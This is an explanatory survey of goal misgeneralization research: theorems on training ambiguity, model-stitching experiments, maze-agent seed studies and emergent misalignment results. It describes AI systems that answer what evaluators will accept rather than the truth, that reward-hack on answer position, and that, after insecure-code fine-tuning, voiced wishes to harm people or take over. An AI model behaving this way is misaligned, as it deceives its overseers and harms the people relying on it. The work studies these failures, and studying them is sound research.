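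Two kinds of agent can do this well. An *honest agent* gives the answer it considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept. The two answers are always the same in training if the engineer judges every piece of code correctly and the agent is capable enough to know the truth. If the AI later receives code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest agent answers "incorrect" and the simulator answers "correct".

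In the lemma's terms, U rewards the most probable answer and Ũ rewards agreement with the evaluator. The environment is ambiguous between them as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but they differ wherever it makes one. Friedl and colleagues conclude that training that does not favor one capable agent over another may produce the simulator even when all the feedback is correct. In that case, better feedback on the same questions cannot help, because the feedback is already correct.

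Imperfect feedback can be worse, because it can reward an agent for giving answers it believes are false. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes from *learnable* ones, where the agent's best guess about the evaluator's judgement differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose that 70% of the code written in a certain style contains a bug, but the engineer evaluating the agent's answers approves 80% of it. When asked whether such code is correct, the agent earns the reward 20% of the time if it answers "incorrect" and 80% of the time if it answers "correct". It therefore maximizes its reward by answering "correct", which it believes is probably false. If the engineer instead reversed the true verdict at random 10% of the time, "incorrect" would match the engineer's judgement in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases, so the honest answer would still earn more reward.

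For learnable mistakes, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is provably an evaluation simulator. The proof relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which adapts optimally to every shift must have learned how its environment works. It therefore requires the same conditions: the agent makes a single decision, the decision affects nothing except the reward, and the best policy changes with the circumstances. Even under these conditions, the result covers only almost all environments.

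### When distinguishing situations are rare

Exact ambiguity is a strict condition, because a program that generates mazes with the cheese in one corner may occasionally put it somewhere else, and the two goals then recommend different moves. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask how rare such mazes must be for a network to end training with a proxy goal.

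They call each possible layout a *level*, and scale every goal so that an agent's total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. One such policy is enough. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese, a mouse that wants the corner may or may not get the cheese. The level is still distinguishing, because the route that misses the cheese is also optimal for reaching the corner.

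Suppose C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Suppose also that training may return any policy whose average true reward is within ε of the maximum. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

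For example, suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 2%, and C is 0.5.

1. Choose a policy that pursues the proxy optimally on every level and, on each distinguishing level, does so in a way that costs more than 0.5 of the true reward. Such a policy exists because the theorem lets the agent see which level it is in and act accordingly.
2. On the 99% of training levels that are non-distinguishing, this policy loses nothing, since whatever is optimal for the proxy is optimal for the true goal too.
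3. On the other 1%, it can lose at most 1 per level. Its average training shortfall is therefore at most 0.01, which is inside the tolerance of 0.02.
4. In deployment it loses more than 0.5 on 90% of levels, so its average shortfall is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Network A fits this pattern with a larger loss of reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for fetching a line and 0 otherwise, and that 1% of training choices are between a gem and a red line. A takes the gem each time and averages 0.99 in training, while B averages 1. In deployment, where 90% of choices are of this kind, A averages 0.10.

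The condition α ≤ ε assumes the worst case, a loss of 1 on every distinguishing level. When the loss is smaller, a share of distinguishing levels above ε may still not exclude the proxy policy. With a loss of 0.6 on each, the policy stays within the tolerance of 0.02 until distinguishing levels exceed 0.02/0.6, or about 3.3% of training. Setting both α and ε to 0 means perfect training with no distinguishing levels, which is close to the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, except that C now measures the damage.

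In the model, the reward remains reliable on distinguishing levels, so training on more of them would push the agent towards the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this assumption in their proposed remedy, minimax-regret training, which concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy.

### Permitted or likely

These theorems establish that some agent with the wrong goal meets the training standard, but not how often training produces such an agent. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise the possibility of misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

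One could object that Friedl and colleagues assume much of their conclusion, because if training may output any capable agent, and one capable agent is bad, then training may output a bad one. But the lemma also shows that a bad capable agent always exists under the stated ambiguity. Whether training really has no bias among capable agents is an empirical question, and a developer with good evidence that it favours honest ones could reject the assumption.

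The toy networks show how much the probabilities can vary while the ambiguity stays the same. Suppose the incoming weights of both units are fixed, and gradient descent trains only the colour readout a and the shape readout b until the yellow line scores 1. Both units have an activation of 1 on the yellow line, so each training step changes a and b by the same amount and their difference stays constant. The trained network prefers the gem if a started larger than b. If the starting values are drawn independently from the same distribution, this happens for half of all random seeds.

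Now suppose the input registers colour twice as strongly as shape, so that a yellow line has the features (2, 1), and start both readouts at 0. Each training step changes a twice as much as b. Training ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, when the yellow line's score reaches 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. The gem, now (2, 0), scores 0.8 and the red line scores 0.2, the same as in network A. Every seed gives this result. The theorems apply equally to both set-ups, since "fetch yellow things" and "fetch lines" are equally consistent with the training data in each, but the chance of learning the proxy rises from one half to 1.

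This update is essentially the one the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for animals that learn from several cues at once. Cues that appear together share a single prediction error, and the more noticeable cue gains more from it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* is inspired by models of this kind. Its premise is that a few hidden variables that change predictably during training can describe an agent's goals. The researchers train agents on one goal object, or on two in succession, and then offer two objects at once to measure which the agents prefer. They aim to predict those preferences from the training history, a kind of evidence the possibility theorems leave out.

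Valle Pérez and colleagues found a general bias towards simple functions, but such a bias does not settle which goal a network learns. The proxy may be simpler than the intended goal, as colour is arguably simpler than shape. In the engineer example, it is hard to say which agent is simpler, because an evaluation simulator needs a model of the engineer's mistakes, while an honest agent needs a way to turn its own beliefs into answers that people can understand.

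### Translating a goal with a map fitted on training data

Comparing the goals inside two networks requires a translation between their hidden layers. If the networks are symmetric copies, transport gives a translation that is correct on every input. When no symmetry is known, researchers usually fit a translation to whatever data they have, so the ambiguity in the training data also affects the translation.

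Networks A and B have the same hidden activations, (relu(x1), relu(x2)), which in training are always (1, 1) or (0, 0). A map from A's hidden units to B's fits the training data perfectly if it leaves both of these vectors unchanged. The identity map and the map that swaps the two units both do this. Under the swap, A's readout (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.8), which is B's readout. A researcher who fitted the swap would therefore conclude that A and B use their hidden layers in the same way and have the same goal, while one who fitted the identity would conclude that they weight colour and shape in opposite ways.

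One can also join the networks by using the map to translate A's activations and feeding the result into B's readout. The table shows what the joined network does with a gem.

| Map from A's units to B's | Error on training inputs | A's gem activations (1, 0) become | Gem's score from B's readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Swap | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Each new unit is the average of both old ones | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

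Least squares returns the averaging map if it breaks ties by choosing the smallest weights. This map removes any preference between the gem and the red line. Other linear maps that fit equally well can give the gem any score.

The swap is wrong because a gem activates B's colour unit, not its shape unit, but no training input reveals the error. Adding a single gem to the fitting data would rule out the swap, because the map would then have to send (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (1, 1), and only the identity does both. Unlike the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with very flexible maps, this one remains when the map is restricted to linear functions, because swapping two units is itself linear.

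### Experiments with stitched networks

*Model stitching* joins real networks in this way. Researchers take the early layers of one trained network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver, and train only a simple connecting layer between them. If the combination performs about as well as the receiver alone, they usually conclude that the two networks represent the data similarly. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) found that CIFAR-10 image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization could be stitched at every layer with little loss of accuracy.

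Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested that conclusion on networks known to rely on different information. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so either colour or shape identified the class. They trained the receiver on digits with random background colours, which forced it to use shape. They trained one of the senders on images of random digits labelled by background colour. Both kinds of network scored over 98% on the original images, where colour and shape agree.

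With the connecting layer fitted on those original images, the colour network appeared compatible with the shape network at every layer tried. The stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone. As in the smaller toy swap, the fitting data do not distinguish the two cues, so the connecting layer can turn "red background" into whatever the receiver expects for the digit 0.

The colour network's activations might still have carried some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured images with no digits and stitched it into a receiver trained on grey digits, fitting and testing the connecting layer on the plain images. The stitched network was 100% accurate, against 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. Clusters of random noise, one for each class, also worked in place of a sender.

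In another experiment, a digit classifier was cut in two and stitched back together using labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This also succeeded, especially in the later layers. It shows that a simple connecting layer can exchange one category for another, as a mistaken translation of a goal would. It does not show that training can select the wrong map when two fit equally well, because the shifted labels required the exchange.

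Some stitches failed, including one from a network trained on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the local texture had been altered. It reached only 49% accuracy when stitched into an ordinary ImageNet network, which scored 76% alone. Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds mainly when the sender separates the classes into tight clusters, whatever information it uses to do so. Widening the clusters of random noise reduced the accuracy, as this explanation predicts.

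Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, changed the data used to fit the map. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's chosen layer responds almost exactly as it did to the original. The receiver may respond quite differently to the two images. They then fit the map on these artificial images so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's own responses to them. If the receiver depends on something that the sender does not respond to, no map can do this well.

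One sender was trained on CIFAR-10 images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class, and the receiver was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. The two looked highly similar in the deeper layers when the fitting data were ordinary images, but the similarity quickly fell to chance with the artificial images. Two networks that differed only in their random seed lost less similarity. The pattern also appeared in other architectures and on a larger image set. Fitting to the original class labels instead of the receiver's responses removed the benefit of the artificial images, because the labels contain no information about how the receiver treats them.

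The method can miss differences that matter for goals, such as the one between networks A and B. Their hidden layers are identical, so neither ignores anything there that the other detects. For non-negative features, only another yellow line has the same hidden activations as a yellow line, so the artificial data would be the same as the training data and the swap would still fit. A and B differ only in their readouts, so the test would have to compare their scores. A very yellow gem with features (1.25, 0) scores 1 in A, the same as a yellow line, but only 0.25 in B. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check the method against.

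### Carrying a utility function between models of the world

The same ambiguity can arise when a single agent changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function over the states of its current model. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the utility function no longer applies. For example, an agent may want a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a model of physics that contains no atoms.

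De Blanc's solution is to match the models by their predictions. Each has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probabilities of moving between states, and another matrix S gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state. He looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ in the other direction. A good pair should let either model simulate the other: translate a state, predict the result of an action, and translate back. Using subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, φ and ψ minimise

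Σ_x D(T1^x ‖ ψ T0^x φ) + D(S1 ‖ S0 φ) + Σ_x D(T0^x ‖ φ T1^x ψ) + D(S0 ‖ S1 ψ),

where D adds up the KL divergences for all the states. (The terms for S follow his description in words, since the printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes do not match.) The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can recognise either end but cannot tell the middle squares apart. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The map φ splits the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand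 end keeps its utility of 1, as intuition suggests.

When one new state fits two old states equally well, the method averages their utilities. An agent that had wanted the second square would now give the middle square a utility of about 0.5. But sometimes two entire maps fit equally well, and de Blanc gives no rule for choosing between them. His program improved φ and ψ by small steps from random starting values and found several local optima. He kept the best of ten runs, which doesn't help if two maps tie for the best score.

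For example, an agent might want the light behind a closed door to be on. It can flip the switch or wait, but it cannot see the light. Its new model has the same structure as its old one, and it has to match the two states in each. Matching on to on and off to off gives a perfect score of 0, but so does matching on to off and off to on, because flipping the switch exchanges the states under either map and the observations are the same in both states. The random starting values would decide which map the program returned. Averaging the two maps would give both states a utility of 0.5, so the agent would no longer care whether the light was on.

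De Blanc's criterion has an advantage over stitching on training data, because it counts every state of the models equally, however rarely the agent visits it. If the models predicted what a gem and a red line look like, a swap of colour and shape would score badly even if the agent had never encountered either object. But this works only if the agent's models already contain those predictions, and predictions about situations absent from training may be guesses.

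In the light example, the mismatched map would go unnoticed for a while if the agent also used it to translate its belief about the light. Its belief and its utility would change together, so it would flip the switch or leave it alone exactly as before. But when someone opened the door and the agent saw that the light was on, it would turn the light off, because its translated utility function assigns 0 to that state.

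## Experiments in which retraining changes the goal

Only experiments can show how often training produces a proxy goal when several goals fit the training data, and whether a second training run produces the same goal as the first.

### The coin at the end of the level

Much of this evidence goes back to Langosco and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses their best-known experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, an arcade-style game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

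An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often than this estimate, so the coin had some influence on its path. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misses.

The agent's behaviour fitted "reach the wall" as well as "run to the right". To test which proxy the agent was following, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time passed through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates over 950 images. The same reward had thus produced different proxies in two parts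 of one system, and a researcher who looked for the agent's goal in the critic would have wrongly concluded that it was to reach the wall.

They also had to distinguish a policy that pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill. In a small grid world, they calculated how probable the policy's path was under a mixture of agents, each seeking some reward, and under a mixture of policies without goals. When they moved the goal square, the policy walked to the square's old position, and this path was about 8 million times more probable under the mixture of agents. When they moved the starting square, the policy got stuck, and they calculated only a 7% probability that it was an agent.

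Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour they observed was consistent across several random seeds, so their results show that training can repeatedly produce the same unintended goal. Showing that retraining can change the goal requires comparing many runs.

### One hundred agents that differ only in seed

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek, uses such a design. They built on the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, but found a flaw in it. Shrinking the images to the size the agent receives made the line invisible in about half of the levels, but the gem in only about 20%. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from mazes where the agent could not see the line.

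They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each with two objects, and recorded which object it reached first. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Because agents could touch an object by accident, they counted reaching the same kind of object first in about 80% of mazes as a full preference.

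With textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several equally capable agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Preferences therefore differed among agents trained on the same task to nearly the same competence.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to how the agent receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and training favours neither. On a black background, a red line does not appear in the green channel. The table gives the expected choices of two idealised agents that each use a single channel.

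| Choice | Agent using the green channel | Agent using the red channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Gem, since it cannot see the line | Line, which looks as it did in training |
| Green line or yellow gem | Line, which looks as it did in training | Gem, since it cannot see the line |
| Red line or green line | Green line | Red line |

The agent in the middle column seems to pursue colour in the first test and shape in the second. The goal "fetch whatever looks like the training object in the green channel" predicts both choices, but neither "fetch yellow things" nor "fetch lines" does. The agent's goal is hard to identify partly because the candidates came from the words people use to describe the objects.

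To test the explanation, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. If the channel determines the goal, an agent's choice between these lines should predict its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56).

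The channel explanation does not account for all the results. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned shape as well as colour. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, should have had no choice of channel, but they still divided evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

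They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and compared the agents' behaviour in 11 kinds of choice. Several agents behaved unusually. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel, and one performed worse than chance when the lines were pure red, green or blue. Of the highly capable agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

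One case in 512 gives a poor estimate of how often such agents arise. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched the results for anything unusual, so finding some unique agents is unsurprising. But Agent-439's preference is well established, because it was measured over 1,000 mazes. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never have seen one like it.

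### Why renumbering cannot account for the preferences

If two of these agents were exact symmetric copies, their preferences over the same 1,000 mazes could differ only through chance in the choice of moves, typically by about two percentage points or less. Agents that prefer opposite objects differ by far more, and matching their hidden units would not remove the difference.

Two agents with the same measured preferences may still differ on a choice that nobody offered them, so matching preferences do not establish that the agents learned the same goal. The experiment also does not show whether the initial weights or the selection of training mazes caused the differences, because the seed changed both.

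### Mixed goals and the effect of earlier training

An agent that picks each object half the time might choose at random, take the nearer one, or respond to some other feature of the maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that which goal an agent pursued on a given occasion was often inexplicable. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, much as an explicit instruction would. The cheese-seeking maze agent fits this proposal, since Mini and colleagues could often predict from distances in the maze whether it would reach the cheese.

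An average preference describes such an agent's goal poorly. "Fetch the gem 50% of the time" and "fetch the gem if it is nearer" can give the same average, but they predict different choices in a maze where the gem is far away. Repeating the test in the same maze, and then changing one feature at a time, would help distinguish them.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young, tests how well an agent's training history predicts its preferences. Brown and Young used 108 agents, each trained in one or two stages. They offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

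Each agent's choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent with one another, although training did not require this. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores determining the probability of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the rest. This supports describing these agents as having goals on the predictive reading, even in new situations.

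Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The agents in the two experiments differed in their images, objects and training, so colour may have no general advantage over shape. Values learned in the first stage also persisted after the second, and a feature that had already gained value slowed the learning of new features.

Their model of this process gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of an object's features to get its value. Training on a goal object raises its value to a target c. If all features are equally noticeable, the weights w change to

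w + ((c − φ · w) / |φ|²) φ,

where φ has a 1 for each feature that the object has and a 0 for the others. Suppose that c = 1 and the weights start at 0. Training on a yellow line gives yellow and line a weight of 0.5 each. Further training on a red line starts from a value of 0.5, since the line's shape already counts, so it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to line. The agent now values a yellow gem at 0.5 and a red gem at 0.25, although its latest training was on a red object. In the opposite order, the two gems would exchange values.

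The full model allows features to differ in how noticeable they are and to affect each other. It has 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

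Each agent had only one seed, so the experiment cannot measure how much a second run with the same history would differ. The model succeeded on histories it had not been fitted to, which suggests that chance did not hide the effect of training. But in the colour-channel experiment, agents with the same history had different preferences. The two results are compatible if history sets the range of likely preferences and the seed determines where in that range an agent falls.

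### Language models trained from different seeds

Language models can also learn the wrong rule from correct feedback. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* describes Gopher, a language model that learned from a few examples to ask questions before evaluating an expression, and then asked redundant ones. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "A". The reward was accurate on every question, but the models learned to prefer that position.

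These are examples of a single wrong goal. The most detailed evidence on variation between runs comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel's *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025). They compared five independently trained copies of each of five Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured the average KL divergence between two copies' next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

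The copies went through four phases. Until about step 16, they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between steps 16 and 256, they grew more alike as each learned how common the tokens were. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they grew apart as they began to use the context. They then slowly became more alike again, larger models faster than smaller ones. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Every model's predictions improved steadily, so two copies can both get closer to the true distribution while moving away from each other.

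After training, the copies agreed closely on common tokens and on words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had at the start, when their predictions were all guesses.

The experiment measures predictions, and copies can predict different next nouns without having different goals. It also used text like the models' training data, so it does not test what the copies would do off-distribution. The trend with size gives some hope that large models learn the same thing from every seed, but the largest model here is tiny by current standards.

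Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite two earlier studies that come closer to testing behaviour outside training. One found, in several kinds of machine learning, that retraining with a new seed can change performance off-distribution while leaving test performance the same. The other compared retrained copies of the language model BERT and found that some were visible outliers on a test of gender bias. Bias in word choice is not a goal, though it can affect the choices of an agent built on the model.

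### Narrow fine-tuning and broad changes

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes said it was willing to harm people or wanted to take over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

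The insecure code fits at least two descriptions, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", which predict different behavior only on subjects other than code. The experiment shows that training can produce a solution closer to the second. But it varies the data as well as the training run, so the broad change in behavior is not by itself evidence about the effect of random seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein added a second seed. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, then had each complete 240 neutral sentences three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The difference between the average scores of the secure and insecure versions was statistically significant for both seeds in two models, one seed in three, and neither in seven.

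| Model | Weights | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

We can't conclude that the seed changed the outcome in exactly three models, because one result can be significant and another not without a significant difference between them. The largest gap between seeds, 1.36, is in DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein call consistent. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how much runs vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from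 the limited number of test questions. Researchers who compare single runs on different training data can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the data.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Training lasted about 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. In Qwen3-235B this was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. On average, models had learned 93% of the task by this checkpoint. Stopping early can therefore prevent much of the broad change, but the best time to stop may differ between runs.

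These tests measure what a model writes, which is weaker evidence about goals than the maze agents' choices. A violent ending to a sentence could come from a character the model is imitating. Most answers in the original study were not misaligned, so the goal "harm people" would predict the model's overall behaviour poorly. If the model has such a goal, that goal is part of a mixture like the one Dorn and colleagues describe. A stronger test would give the model tools and a chance to act on what it writes.

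### Value preferences after several stages of training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured models' choices between fixed answers, which are easier to score than free text. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied the share of training examples that took each side to set a model's leaning, then tested the model on questions left out of training. Its answers to those questions shifted in the same direction, but less than its answers to the training questions.

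Retraining on the same data also left language models with different preferences, depending on the method and, as in the mazes, on earlier training. The researchers gave 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B leanings that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then retrained each copy on the same balanced set of opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, removed most of the initial leaning. Direct preference optimization, which trains it to rank one answer above another, left most of the leaning in place.

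Models with similar final leanings could also differ in how easy they were to change. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages, those that had started neutral were easier to shift than those that had leaned Republican throughout. Changing the weights flipped both groups most often, at rates of 36% for the first group and 20% for the second. The models' earlier leanings may explain this difference, but the reason may instead be that the second group had stronger leanings at the end, since Liu and colleagues counted every model with a Democratic agreement score below 0.4 as leaning Republican.

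### Evidence that separate runs converge

Several results suggest that repeated training often gives similar results. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations, with accuracy converted to a score between 0 and 1. The gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061, equivalent to about 3 percentage points of accuracy for a model well above chance. In a tenth of cases it exceeded 0.160, or about 8 points. Most results were therefore stable, but the test concerned grammar, where the training text strongly favours one answer.

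Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, ran a test closer to the question of goals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better than the other and yet gave more aligned answers elsewhere. Such a pair would suggest that there is a second solution with the same skill and better general behaviour.

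With 24 test questions, the largest gap the researchers found was about 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 questions about everyday matters and to about 2 with 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Noise inflates the largest of many gaps, so we would expect this shrinkage if the schedules made little or no difference. How well a run fitted the financial advice predicted its broad misalignment much better than its schedule did. The result does not rule out a better solution, because the researchers used only one dataset for this test and varied the schedule instead of the starting point.

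Models fine-tuned on different data can also misbehave at similar rates, though not necessarily in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 168 unrelated prompts at rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of these behaviours. For example, two models might each misbehave in 30% of answers, one mostly by deceiving people and the other mostly by encouraging violence. Comparing only their totals would wrongly suggest that they share a goal.

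Model size seems to affect how much results vary between seeds. Larger Pythia models agreed more closely across seeds, and emergent misalignment appeared with both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion weights. If these trends hold, larger models may be more predictable from one run to the next without being closer to what their developers intended.

The evidence for convergence and the evidence for variation may also be compatible. Emergent misalignment arises late in training, so two runs with different seeds may differ mainly in how soon it begins. Training both for longer would show whether they reach the same level. The experiments also started from different kinds of weights. The maze agents in the colour experiment began from independent random weights, while fine-tuned copies of a language model begin from the same pre-trained weights and inherit any tendencies those weights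 produce. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Agreement between such copies is therefore weak evidence that models pre-trained from different seeds would agree.

The Pythia experiment used independent starting weights, but it measured next-token predictions on familiar kinds of text. A direct test would require pre-training a large model several times with different seeds, giving every copy the same fine-tuning, and offering them the same choices between rival goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such repeated training infeasible for the largest models and warn that a finding about one trained model may not hold after retraining with another seed.

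## What behaviour on every input leaves open about the reward

Even if retraining always produced the same function, and an observer knew its output on every input, the observer still could not identify the one reward function the agent pursues, because many reward functions make exactly the same choices optimal. In the earlier sections, many weight settings computed one function. Here the weights and the function stay fixed, and only the reward that the observer ascribes to the agent changes, so reordering units or transporting probes cannot remove the ambiguity.

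The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and reaches a state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. These probabilities are the environment's *dynamics*. Later rewards count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for each step, so the agent's total, or *return*, is

R(s0, a0, s1) + γ R(s1, a1, s2) + γ² R(s2, a2, s3) + …

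An optimal policy has the highest average return.

### Scaling and shaping a reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. An agent that earns 1 point for cheese and one that earns 10 points behave identically.

A less obvious change comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*, and let

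R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the added terms contribute

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + … = −Φ(s0).

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel, and the last term shrinks to zero as the path grows longer. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s0), which depends only on the starting state. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The proof doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so the result holds in every environment with the same discount.

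Designers use *potential shaping* to reward an agent for progress. If they just give a maze agent one point for each step towards the cheese, it can collect points forever by stepping back and forth. With a potential, a step away loses about as many points as the step towards the cheese gained. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or positive scaling may make the agent's policy suboptimal.

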